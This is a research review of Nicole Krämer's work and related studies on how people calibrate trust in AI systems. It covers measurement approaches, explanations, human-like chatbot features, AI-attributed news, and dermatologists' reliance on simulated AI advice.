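# Nicole Krämer's research on trust in AI systems and algorithmic decisions

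## What calibrated trust is and how to measure it

Nicole Krämer is a social psychologist who studies how people deal with machines that talk, advise and decide. She has been professor of social psychology, media and communication at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany since 2007. Her CV on the university's *Leitung des Fachgebiets Sozialpsychologie* page lists a 2001 doctorate on the emotional effects of body language, for which she used computer animation, and a second thesis in 2006 on the social effects of virtual helpers. In the interview that Krämer and Steffen published as *Let's Talk AI with Nicole Krämer*, she says she has worked in the field for over twenty years, the last five of them on AI. Since November 2025 she has directed the Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security, succeeding the data scientist Emmanuel Müller (*Professor Nicole Krämer appointed as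 new Director, succeeding Professor Emmanuel Müller*, 2025). On the University Alliance Ruhr website, she says she aims to find out how people understand AI systems and how they "perceive, develop and maintain trust". She usually works on this with colleagues, one of whom, Magdalena Wischnewski, is the first author of several of the studies.

### The basic terms

In this research, trust is the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal, even though the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. The definition goes back to John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work on trust in automation. Under this definition, trust is only possible when the outcome is uncertain and matters to someone.

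A system's trustworthiness is how much it deserves trust, which depends above all on how reliable it is. Its perceived trustworthiness is how much a person believes it deserves trust. Trust is calibrated when the two match. A driver who keeps following a navigation system when its directions plainly don't fit the road overtrusts it, while someone who dismisses a correct warning from an autopilot undertrusts it.

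Trust is how people feel about a system, and reliance is whether they follow its advice. The two often go together, but a person with no time to check may follow a system they distrust, and a person who trusts a system may still do the job by hand because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious.

Krämer's reason for caring about the match is ethical. In the interview with Steffen, she said the most unethical thing would be to deploy systems that people trust but that don't deserve it. She regards early ChatGPT as an example, because it handled dialogue so well that people trusted it more than they should have until its false statements became obvious. Two weeks before its release, she said, she would have told any journalist that such a thing was 50 years away.

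Krämer wants lay people to be able to judge how reliable a system is. To study this, researchers have to measure both the system and the person and then compare the two measurements, which is harder than it sounds. For the system, she mentions formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) and estimates of the system's uncertainty.

### The 2023 survey

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed experiments that tried to match people's trust to what a system can do. They searched in August and again in November 2022, found over 1,000 papers and kept 96. A paper had to be peer-reviewed and report quantitative data from human participants. The most demanding rule was that the researchers had to measure trust, state or vary how good the system was, and compare the two. An experiment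 that only showed that people trusted a system more when given an explanation would be excluded, because without knowing how good the system was, nobody can tell whether the extra trust was a good thing.

The 96 papers cover automated systems such as alarms, robots and self-driving cars, and only eight referred specifically to AI. The laboratory studies had 72 participants on average, often students, and few teams recruited experts even for expert tasks such as screening baggage. There were no field studies. Most researchers set the system's reliability themselves. Ewart de Visser and colleagues, for example, had people work with a system that was right 100% of the time, then 67%, then 50%, and finally 0%.

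### Three ways to measure calibration

Most of these teams compared groups by having people rate a more reliable system and a less reliable one. They counted trust as calibrated if the more reliable system got significantly higher ratings. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this test is purely relative.

In an invented example, researchers ask people to rate the reliability of two systems from 0 to 100. The system that is right 90% of the time gets an average rating of 95, and the one that is right 60% of the time gets 85. People rate the better system higher, which is enough to pass the test. But they overrate the better system by 5 points and the worse one by 25, and anyone who relies on the worse system because of its rating will be taking advice that is wrong 40% of the time.

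Other teams correlated trust with reliability across several levels. The survey favors this approach because it ties ratings to what the systems can actually do. But a correlation doesn't measure how high the ratings are or how steeply they rise with reliability. With two more invented systems, right 70% and 80% of the time and rated 88 and 92, the correlation across all four is 0.998, yet people still overrate every system. Their ratings rise by only about a third of a point for each point of real reliability. Stephanie Merritt and colleagues, who used a measure of this type, warned that people whose trust changes a lot with reliability may be overreacting.

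The remaining approach compares people's behavior, rather than their ratings, with ideal behavior. Theodore Jensen and colleagues asked people to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, either by checking each image themselves or by handing it to an automated aid. Participants got credit for both speed and accuracy. The researchers could use the aid's reliability to work out how many images a person should hand over. If that number were between 10 and 18, handing over 18 might be overtrust and handing over 10 undertrust. This method at least shows whether people trust too much or too little, and 18 of the papers had a measure like it. But behavior has causes other than trust. A tired participant, for example, may hand over more images just to get through them. The method also needs a task in which people can accept or refuse each piece of advice. In a self-driving car, a researcher can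 observe little more than when the driver takes the wheel.

Whichever of the three researchers choose, they still face the problem that trust and reliability are measured on different scales. The invented example avoided this by using the same scale for both. Real trust questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements about the system, and a 4 out of 5 has no equivalent in percent correct. Wischnewski and colleagues concede that this makes direct comparison impossible. They recommend avoiding the relative test, deciding beforehand what will count as over- or undertrust, and combining questionnaires with measures of behavior.

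### Four design choices

The survey's authors also sorted the remedies that researchers had tried, by four choices a designer has to make.

Designers can choose whether to inform people before, during or after they use a system. Siddartha Khastgir and colleagues told people in advance what an autonomous vehicle could and could not do. Trust rose for both the more capable and the less capable vehicle, and accidents with the less capable one fell. Someone looking only at trust ratings could mistake this result for a failure, because people trusted the weaker system more.

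Another choice is what trust should rest on. The authors consider trust warranted when it rests on what the system can do. A human-like voice or a well-known brand also raises trust, but without making the system more reliable, so they call that trust unwarranted and point out that such cues can make bad systems look good. They also report a different view from Alon Jacovi and colleagues, who hold that trust is warranted when it is caused by the system keeping to some contract. Trust that comes from a human-like appearance would then count if the contract included that appearance. The survey leaves open whether designers may use human-like features at all, and these are hard to avoid in robots. Krämer and colleagues later ran an experiment on explanations and human-like wording.

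Designers can also treat all users alike or adapt to each one. Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada built an adaptive system that showed users a cue only when they relied on it while its accuracy was low, or ignored it while its accuracy was high. These users did better than users who saw performance information all the time. According to the survey, adaptive systems have great potential because they take over work that static ones leave to the user. However, they have to detect over- and undertrust as they happen, which requires measuring trust in real time.

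Finally, the content of the message can vary. Performance information covers how often the system is right or how confident it is. Process information, such as an explanation, covers how the system reached a result. Users then have to work out what that implies about its reliability, and some will do this much better than others.

### What the 96 studies found

People notice on their own which systems are better, but in some studies they trusted weak systems too much and strong ones too little.

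People also react unevenly to changes in reliability. In one of the experiments, they judged a system that had dropped from perfect to 80% reliability to be worse than one that had been at 80% throughout. They also did not give systems full credit for improving. Wischnewski and colleagues consider this critical because the reliability of real systems varies with the situation, and they suggest a training phase as one possible remedy. Two people using the same system can also trust it differently because of their earlier experience with it. Jing Chen and colleagues found that false alarms reduced trust more than misses did.

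Attempts to make systems more transparent had mixed results, especially when they used explanations. One team found that explanations of single predictions had no effect on calibration, another found that visual explanations helped, and a third found that explanations helped only when the system was unreliable. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw more of a model's workings were worse at catching its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in. Uncertainty displays often helped, but people overtrusted the displays that were unreliable.

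Some of this disagreement may come from how studies measure trust. If the most common test cannot distinguish overtrust from undertrust, two experiments can easily produce conflicting results about an explanation even when it affected people the same way in both.

Only two of the 96 papers were medical. The search found various other health papers, but many failed the inclusion rule because they set out to raise trust regardless of the system's abilities. The authors speculate that people in health care generally undertrust automation, which would explain why researchers there wanted to increase trust. Krämer has since worked on a study with dermatologists.

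### What has changed since 2022

The survey's searches ended on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it describes the field before much of the research was about chatbots. Both the theory and the measures have changed since then.

The main theoretical addition came in 2025. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, asked how a person gets from a system's actual trustworthiness to a perception of it. Their answer, the trustworthiness assessment model, borrows from psychological work on how people judge each other's personalities. Nobody can see trustworthiness directly, any more than they can see extraversion. People infer it from cues, and four things have to go right:

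- The cue must be relevant. Performance on the task is, while the popularity of the brand says much less.
- It must be available. The quality of the training data would be informative, but users often have no access to it.
- The person must detect it, which is unlikely if it sits behind an inconspicuous link.
- The person must use it properly. People tend, for instance, to give an early error more weight than a later one.

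Many cues come from other people, such as a colleague's recommendation or a certification label. These cues reflect the standards of whoever produced them, which may differ from the user's.

In this model, a system's trustworthiness depends partly on the standards of the person judging it. A novice who wants to do better than they would alone may be well served by 85% accuracy, while an expert may need 95%. If two patients both demand 90% accuracy, a skin-cancer detector that is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin is more trustworthy for the patient with light skin. The model corrects an acknowledged simplification in the 2023 survey, which used a system's capabilities as the benchmark and left out its purpose and inner workings. However, researchers can no longer check everyone's trust against a single number, and Schlicker and colleagues accept that a person can raise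 a system's trustworthiness by lowering their standards.

They are also wary of the term "calibrated trust", which different researchers use for an accurate perception, for trust that fits the system's accuracy, and for correct behavior. They think a worse problem is that the term encourages people to confuse an accurate assessment with a justified one. If the manual for the invented 60% system put the figure at 85% and users had nothing else to go on, their rating of 85 was wrong but reasonable, and the remedy is a better manual.

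Other researchers soon adopted the model. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) applied it to investment software, and *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) used it to compare a university's chatbot with ChatGPT.

Krämer helped to build a new questionnaire for measuring trust in AI. In *Trust in automated systems as a multidimensional psychological construct*, Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers have to quantify perceived trust properly before they can relate it to accuracy or fairness. Their 30 questions, derived from the answers of 883 people, cover global trust and five narrower facets: perceived performance, integrity, unbiasedness, transparency and vigilance. In *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)*, a second study with 1,204 people confirmed the six-part structure and showed that older scales mostly capture global trust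 and largely miss vigilance. Scharowski and Perrig tested an existing questionnaire on 1,485 people and found that it measured trust and distrust as two separate things, which casts doubt on the assumption that they are opposite ends of a single dimension.

Researchers at Krämer's center, though not Krämer herself, then tried to measure calibration as a distance, which the survey had found missing. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 skin images each, along with an AI system's verdicts. For each image, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate it was. The researchers then calculated how far these ratings were from the system's real performance. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. The set of images participants saw explained about 31% of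 the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, and the introduction they had read beforehand explained about 3% more. The researchers conclude that experience with the system matters more than advance information.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The AI was right more often on some sets than on others, so a person who answered 70 every time would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another without noticing any difference between them. The raw trust ratings don't have this problem, and in them the set of images explained 6.4% and the introduction a further 5.4%. For anyone designing a questionnaire, it may matter more that the three ratings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93. Participants barely distinguished trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, which the theory treats as separate concepts.

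Partly for reasons like these, some researchers now prioritize measures of behavior. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, which means telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well on most tests without making that distinction. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, most of them from 2023 or later, but no agreement on which measure to use.

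Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make the more basic objection that calibration presupposes a known correct answer and a fixed decision. In their example, a hiker asks an AI system which of two paths is shorter and gets the right answer. But the path has no shelter from the storm, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker's trust was perfectly calibrated, but the hiker had asked the wrong question. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration works for well-defined problems, which include most tasks in the 2023 survey, such as spotting potholes or screening bags. Krämer's own example, ChatGPT, fits only partly, because an invented fact can be checked but the question of whether to leave a job has no known correct answer.

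## Explanations, human-like wording, and human or AI sources

Krämer wants to know whether people have to understand an AI system to trust it, or whether understanding plays no role. In Krämer and Steffen's interview, she says that researchers in explainable AI often look for ways to show experts how a system reached its result. She is more interested in what lay people can learn. A useful explanation of ChatGPT might be that it uses statistics to predict the most probable next word, and that with a large enough database this produces human-like sentences. She suspects that most people don't know much about this.

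### Explaining why, and why not

In *Let Me Explain What I Did or What I Would Have Done* (2024), Szczuka, Horstmann and four colleagues, including Krämer, tested two kinds of explanation on 762 people. Some participants read why the system had given its result. Others read a contrastive explanation of why it had given that result and not a different one. The researchers also varied whether the system referred to itself or used neutral wording. This made four groups, and a fifth got no explanation.

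These invented sentences, for an online shop that recommends tents, show roughly how the four versions differ:

| | Neutral wording | Self-referring wording |
|---|---|---|
| Why | "The system recommended the large tent because customers with similar purchases chose it." | "I recommended the large tent because customers with similar purchases chose it." |
| Why not | "The system would have recommended the small tent if you had bought gear for one person." | "I would have recommended the small tent if you had bought gear for one person." |

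Someone in the group without an explanation would see only "Recommended: the large tent."

Explanations improved people's understanding. Participants found contrastive explanations more complex, but those explanations led to higher factual understanding, which is what people got right about the system rather than how well they felt they understood it. This is possibly because a contrastive explanation includes a condition that would have changed the result, so readers learn something about the rule as well as the case. Designers who choose the explanation users find simpler would probably choose the one they learn less from.

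The wording made no difference to either trust or understanding.

In this design, the explanation and the wording varied, but the system's accuracy did not. Under the 2023 survey's inclusion rule, these results therefore can't show whether anyone's trust became better calibrated.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports an experiment that also favors contrastive explanations, though less clearly. It deals with programs that choose their actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Participants saw a full explanation of what the program did, a contrastive one, or none. The contrastive explanations were shorter because they covered only the difference between two actions. There was some evidence that people preferred them and that they raised trust, perceived understanding and confidence that the system was correct. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over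 giving none.

Explanations can make a bad result more convincing. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants and an algorithm's rating of each applicant's suitability. Three ratings were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also got explanations of the ratings. Participants departed further from the inaccurate ratings than from the accurate ones, so they did notice the errors. But those who got explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than those who didn't. The explanations made little difference for accurate ratings.

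Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the opposite: that an explanation would show people which parts of the CV to check, and so help them see the mismatch. All the errors in this experiment were underestimates, so it's unclear whether an explanation would have the same effect when a weak applicant is rated too highly.

People can evidently understand a result without noticing that it is wrong. For example, someone may understand that an algorithm marked an applicant down for a gap in the CV but never ask whether the gap should count. As for Krämer's question, early users of ChatGPT trusted it without understanding it, and the job-applicant experiment suggests that an explanation can increase people's reliance on a system when they should rely on it less.

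Instead of following an explanation, people can trust a certificate showing that a third party has checked the system. Nur Cetinkaya, a doctoral candidate in Krämer's group, lists both trust in explainable AI and certificates among her research interests on the University of Duisburg-Essen website. She and Krämer published *Between transparency and trust* in 2025.

### Sounding like a person

The result for self-referring wording is surprising given a theory that Krämer herself uses. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that computers are social actors, meaning that people react to machines much as they react to other people. Krämer applies this to ChatGPT. She told Steffen that people think it is human-like simply because it talks, and that they "immediately apply all their social notions" to it. If so, one would expect people to trust a system that calls itself "I" somewhat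 more than one that doesn't.

The theory and the result could both be right. If being addressed in full sentences is enough to trigger the social reaction, the neutral version triggers it too, and adding "I" would make no difference. Researchers could test this by comparing both versions with one that gives the same explanation without sentences, for instance as a chart. It's also possible that people treat the system as a person but don't trust it more for that reason, since they don't trust every person they talk to.

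Or the effect may be small. If the groups were equal, about 305 people read each wording. A comparison of that size will usually detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, but could easily miss a difference half that large.

Krämer has since tested other human-like features on chatbots. In *Tricking into Trusting?*, Krämer, Lamia and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 617 people. They varied whether ChatGPT showed typing behavior, as if someone were writing the reply, and whether it addressed the person individually. They then measured trust in its ability, integrity and benevolence (whether it means well). The only effect of either feature was that typing behavior raised trust in ChatGPT's benevolence. This effect was no stronger in people who tend to see human qualities in things.

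Typing behavior has nothing to do with whether ChatGPT's answers are true, so this extra trust would count as unwarranted in the survey's terms. It may do little harm when someone is checking a fact, because trust in the system's ability did not change. It could matter more when people ask for advice on money or contracts, where they may care whether the adviser is on their side. Krämer also warns that people can form one-sided relationships with chatbots, according to RC Trust's *Nicole Krämer discusses consumer implications of AI chatbots at NRW ministry event* (2026). Still, *Tricking into trusting?* tested two features against three kinds of trust, which gave it at least six chances to find an effect, and the study needs repeating because it found only one.

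In another chatbot study from the group, *My AI is not My (Virtual) Friend* (Krämer, Kühn and Horstmann, 2025), human-like design cues again did not foster trust. Researchers at the University of Basel came to a more positive conclusion about personalized chatbots. Kern (2025) reported in *Conversing with chatbots* that people tend to see such chatbots as human-like, which makes people more willing to use them and share personal information with them. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because people can be willing to use a chatbot or tell it things without thinking it more reliable.

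### Saying that the author is an AI

If people treat machines like people, it shouldn't matter much whether a text is attributed to a journalist or an algorithm. Other theories predict that it will matter. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people assume that machines are objective and so trust them more. Research on algorithm aversion finds instead that people prefer humans, especially after seeing a machine make a mistake.

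People tend to accept news they agree with too quickly and to be overcritical of news they don't. In *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, Wischnewski and Krämer (2022) hoped that the machine heuristic could reduce this tendency. If people think of machines as unbiased, they might judge an unwelcome article more fairly when an AI has written it.

The researchers recruited 477 people and had each read a short article for or against gender-neutral language, a divisive topic in Germany. A human wrote both articles, but the researchers told half of the participants that a news algorithm had written theirs. Participants then rated how accurate, authentic and believable the article was. The analysis covered the 394 who had an opinion on the issue.

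People who agreed with the article rated it more than a point higher on a seven-point scale than people who disagreed. The AI byline narrowed this gap, but not in the way the researchers had predicted. Readers who agreed with the article trusted it less when they thought an AI had written it, while those who disagreed trusted it no more. The regression implies a drop of about 0.4 points for an agreeing reader with average views about machines. It is hard to say whether this made anyone's trust more accurate, because the article's quality was the same under both bylines and nobody had measured it.

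The byline's effect also depended on how strongly people believed that machines work objectively and accurately. People who strongly believed this trusted the article more under the AI byline, and people who didn't trusted it less. The effect changed direction at about 4.3 on a seven-point scale, a little above the average answer of 3.8. However, participants answered the questions about machines after reading the article, so their reaction to it may have influenced their answers.

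Wischnewski and Krämer (2024) did not replicate the 2022 effect on agreeing readers in *Does Polarizing News Become Less Polarizing When Written by an AI?* In their study, 508 people read about the same topic, and the analysis covered 428 of them. One group read that the author was AlgoInfo, an algorithm working "without human supervision", and the other that it was a staff reporter named Kim Haas. Readers found the article equally credible either way, and the byline did not change how much they favored articles they agreed with. Since the two studies had similar samples, the 2022 effect was probably either small or a fluke.

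The follow-up did find that people considered AlgoInfo less trustworthy than Kim Haas, though equally competent. They also felt less enthusiasm, but not less anger, when reading its article. None of the theories fully explains these results. The equal credibility fits the idea that people treat machines like people, but the lower trustworthiness does not. The introductions may have evened out the ratings of competence, since both described the author as following common quality standards.

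Americans in a larger experiment reacted much more strongly. *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (2025) compared how 2,011 people judged news from AI, sources on their own political side, and sources on the other side. They rated AI news as negatively as news from the other side, both for trustworthiness and for their willingness to read it. This held for divisive and ordinary topics, and regardless of what people thought of AI, whereas people's views about machines made a difference in the 2022 experiment.

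The country and the date could explain part of the contrast, but the task probably matters more. Wischnewski and Krämer assigned everyone an article of about 240 words, so people could base their ratings on the text itself. The American experiment imitated a situation with many sources to choose from, where a label has more influence. An AI label may therefore have most of its effect by discouraging people from reading the article at all, which an experiment that assigns the article would miss.

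When a source isn't labeled as human or AI, people have to guess which it is, and their opinions influence the guess. Wischnewski, Krämer and two colleagues studied this with Twitter profiles in *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!* (2021).

How people judge an AI may also depend on its task. In *Trust in AI Chatbots* (2024), which Krämer co-authored, Ramrath, Scharmann and colleagues showed 594 people a video of ChatGPT doing a task. Some tasks had a factual answer, such as giving driving directions from Duisburg to Münster. Others were more a matter of taste, such as writing a poem about country life in the style of Goethe. People rated ChatGPT's expertise higher for the factual tasks (3.66 versus 3.34 on a five-point scale), but trust hardly differed (3.06 versus 2.98), and neither did the intention to use ChatGPT (3.69 versus 3.71). Ramrath and colleagues emphasize an indirect effect, in which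 the task changes perceived expertise, which then affects risk, trust, usefulness and finally use. But the effect has little practical importance, since people were about equally inclined to use ChatGPT for both kinds of task.

### Telling people about a system's limits

Designers can also tell users where a system is likely to fail. Ventura and colleagues tried this in their skin-image experiment, where the system showed a melanoma score for each image, a reliability score based on how familiar that kind of image was to the system, and a map of the areas that most influenced the result.

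Before they began, participants got one of five introductions. One group saw no example predictions, a second saw two confident ones, a third saw two unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth, the limitations group, also saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same skin could change the prediction a lot.

Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. Only the limitations group and the group without examples differed fairly consistently, and that depended on the measure. The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the system's performance. The two groups differed in calibration on three of the six for trust in single predictions, and on four for estimates of accuracy. On the general trust questionnaire, the difference between the groups disappeared once the researchers controlled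 for factors such as how much people already tended to trust AI. The researchers write in the summary that disclosing limitations "reliably" affects calibration for single cases, but these results don't support so strong a claim.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the examples, because the limitations group had seen both. The fairer comparison is with the group that saw the same mix of examples without the warning, and those two groups did not differ significantly. Examples alone had no significant effect either. The warning and the examples may only work together, or each may have an effect too small to detect with an average of 84 people per group.

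## Testing whether people follow AI advice when it is right

Someone who agrees with an AI system may be following its advice, or may have reached the same answer alone. To tell the difference, researchers have the person judge a case, see the AI's advice, and then judge the case again. They deliberately make some of the advice wrong, and the person doesn't know which. This two-step test is now standard, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it.

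### The two formulas

If every answer is either right or wrong, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can combine in eight ways. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out the four in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because then nobody can tell whom the person relied on. They use the other four to calculate two shares:

Relative AI reliance = (cases in which the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the right answer) ÷ (all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right)

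Relative self-reliance = (cases in which the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong)

Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, while someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse, so both measures are needed. To score high on both, a person has to tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach 100% on both, since some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could spot.

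They tried the measures on 199 lay people who had to pick out fake hotel reviews. Relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. In a group that also saw which words had influenced the AI most, relative AI reliance was 39%, while relative self-reliance was about the same at 69%. Explanations did better here than in the job-applicant experiment, although the rise in relative AI reliance was only just significant (p = 0.05).

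### Art images

Alisa Küper, a researcher in Krämer's department, first studied which people follow such advice in a task with low stakes. In *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, Küper and Krämer (2024) had 250 people match art images to periods with an AI's help. Three traits predicted how much people trusted the AI: their propensity to trust technology (a lasting tendency to trust technical systems before knowing them), how much they enjoy engaging with technology, and how well they believe they can control it. Trust in turn affected reliance, so the traits influenced reliance indirectly.

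Most people know little about art periods, so they may have had little besides their feelings about technology to guide them. Doctors who judge skin lesions for a living have much more relevant knowledge to draw on.

### 223 dermatologists

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), including Krämer, ran the test with dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Most participants were recruited through a single email to all members of the Professional Association of German Dermatologists. Between June and September 2023, 256 people responded, and the analysis covered 223 of them. They had 15.5 years of experience on average, ranging from 0 to 50.

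Each doctor judged 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malign"). The AI's verdict then appeared on a second slider, and the doctor could revise the first answer. The researchers simulated the AI, made it wrong on five of the images, and told the doctors it was 80% accurate.

Answers from 61 to 100 counted as right for a malignant lesion, and answers from 1 to 40 counted as right for a benign one. Answers from 41 to 60 always counted as wrong. This scoring can miss some of the AI's influence. Suppose a doctor rates a malignant lesion at 10, sees the AI's rating of 83 and changes the rating to 55. The doctor has moved more than halfway toward the advice and might well order a biopsy, but the case counts as not following it.

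The 223 doctors and 24 images produced 5,352 cases:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |

The AI could have corrected the doctors in 1,384 cases, and they switched to its answer in 139, so relative AI reliance was 10%. It could have misled them in 569 cases, and they kept their own answer in 487, so relative self-reliance was 86%. The doctors relied on themselves more, and on the AI less, than the lay people judging hotel reviews and, according to Küper and colleagues, than the people in the art study.

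The advice therefore corrected 139 errors and caused 82. After including the nine cases in which doctors changed their answer against the advice, the net gain is 54 right answers, or one percentage point (from 64% to 65%). That is about one extra right answer for every four doctors. The gain is statistically significant, but the test result (t = 3.3 with 223 people) implies an effect of only about 0.2 standard deviations. The paper reports a Cohen's d of 4.5, but that figure is the standard deviation of the change, measured in percentage points.

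Doctors who accepted all the advice would have been right 79% of the time, and doctors who always knew when to switch would have reached 90%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, because their unsure answers counted as wrong and the AI never gave an unsure answer.

### Could the doctors tell good advice from bad?

Küper and colleagues predicted that the doctors would rely more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. They measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a fraction of their initial distance from it. A doctor who starts at 70, receives advice of 83 and moves to 76.5 has a weight of 0.5. The average was about 0.1 for both kinds of advice, but it was significantly higher for correct advice. The researchers conclude that the doctors could to some extent distinguish good advice from bad.

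The counts in the table are less encouraging, because wrong advice turned 14% of the doctors' right answers into wrong ones, while right advice corrected only 10% of their wrong answers. The weight of advice also includes cases where the doctor and the AI agreed from the start, and these were more common when the AI was right. Some of the difference may therefore come from doctors becoming surer of what they already thought.

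On the other hand, the five images with wrong advice, which Küper and colleagues had picked at random, happened to be harder. Before seeing any advice, doctors were right on 51% of them and on 67% of the others. A doctor who gets a hard image right is probably less sure of the answer and more easily persuaded to change it. Küper and colleagues recommend controlling for difficulty in future studies. Until someone does, it remains unclear how well dermatologists can recognize bad advice.

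### Which doctors followed the advice

Doctors who said they trusted the system more also followed it more, as the researchers had predicted. They had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. But the relationship was weak, with trust explaining about 6% of the differences in the weight of advice. The paper reports 24% and 21% for the two reliance measures, but these figures appear to be correlations, since the test statistics printed beside them imply that trust explained about 6% and 4%.

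Doctors who generally trust technology trusted this system more, and so followed it more, whether it was right or wrong. Through this added trust, each extra point on the five-point scale for propensity to trust technology raised relative AI reliance by about 2.5 percentage points and lowered relative self-reliance by about 3.

More experienced doctors, by contrast, trusted the system less and followed it less. Lower trust explained only part of the difference in how much they followed it, and that part was tiny, at roughly two percentage points of relative AI reliance for 20 more years of practice. Experienced doctors were also harder to mislead. Yet years of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy, either before or after the advice. Doctors with up to five years of experience gained 0.7 points from the AI and the others gained 1.1, but the difference was not significant.

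The remaining predictions failed. Enjoying technology and feeling in control of it predicted neither trust nor reliance, although both had predicted trust in the art study. Need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys hard thinking, also predicted neither. Küper and colleagues suggest that doctors judge the advice by what they know about skin rather than by their attitudes to technology. They had also expected the link between trust and reliance to depend on doctors' confidence in their first answer, which they inferred from how close the slider was to either end. It didn't, although confident doctors moved less toward the advice.

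These paths are uncertain, partly because the researchers analyzed each trait separately after their planned model of all the traits fit the data badly. The separate analyses can't show whether experience still matters among doctors who are equally inclined to trust technology. The trust questionnaire also asked about a system the doctors had already used, so trust may have led them to follow the advice, but following it may also have raised their trust.

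### Different advice for novices and experienced doctors

Küper and colleagues recommend different designs for different users. Less experienced doctors who readily trust technology need help spotting the AI's errors, for example information about the system's limits. Experienced doctors need reasons to reconsider their first judgment, which explanations of the AI's advice could provide.

They didn't test either recommendation, and later experiments suggest that explanations can improve or worsen decisions. Khanna, Wang and colleagues paid 257 medical students for correct diagnoses. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong, because they made all advice more persuasive. If those effects stayed the same at any level of AI accuracy, explanations would help overall whenever the AI was right more than about 52% of the time,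 with a net gain of about 2.5 points at 80%. Explanations may be more useful to an experienced doctor who ignores nearly all advice than to a novice who already follows too much of it.

The kind of explanation probably matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had radiologists assess patient cases either without AI or with an AI that gave a diagnosis alone, a list of possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation. According to LMU Klinikum (2026), the radiologists were most accurate with the step-by-step explanation, which they could check against their own knowledge.

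### How far the results apply to a clinic

The dermatologists were unpaid volunteers recruited by email, so they may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues. Some may also have put in little effort. The easiest response in a two-step test is to leave the slider where it is, and a doctor who always does this scores 100% on relative self-reliance, so the 86% may partly reflect indifference rather than judgment.

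They also saw only images, not the patients themselves. A dermatologist in a clinic can ask how long a mole has been there, feel it, and compare it with the patient's other moles. This information might make doctors rely even less on the AI, or it might show them that the AI could be right.

The study put no real patients at risk of a missed cancer. In practice, an unnecessary biopsy usually does less harm than an untreated melanoma. In a survey cited in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to do a biopsy if an AI called a lesion malignant that they thought was benign. In the reverse case, 73% said that the AI calling the lesion benign would not make them less likely to do one. Ignoring the AI in that case may be sensible caution. The overall figure of 10% combines both types of disagreement, so it doesn't show how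 many of the 1,245 refusals were rejections of a benign verdict.

The data are also from 2023, and doctors who have used AI since then may treat its advice differently. The researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong, so the study shows how doctors treat advice, not how accurate medical AI is now. Still, the study is unusual because it tested professionals on the kind of task they do at work, while 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review tested novices.

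### Does deciding first change the decision?

A group at the University of Bremen has since tested the two-step procedure itself. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from 298 of the 300 people they recruited. Participants imagined working in a student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for four of the students. About half saw its advice immediately, while the others had to decide first.

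Researchers often recommend asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice, to make them think for themselves. Here, doing so raised the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 60%. This surprised Spillner and colleagues, because careless participants would be expected to stick with their first choice. Instead, participants who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion.

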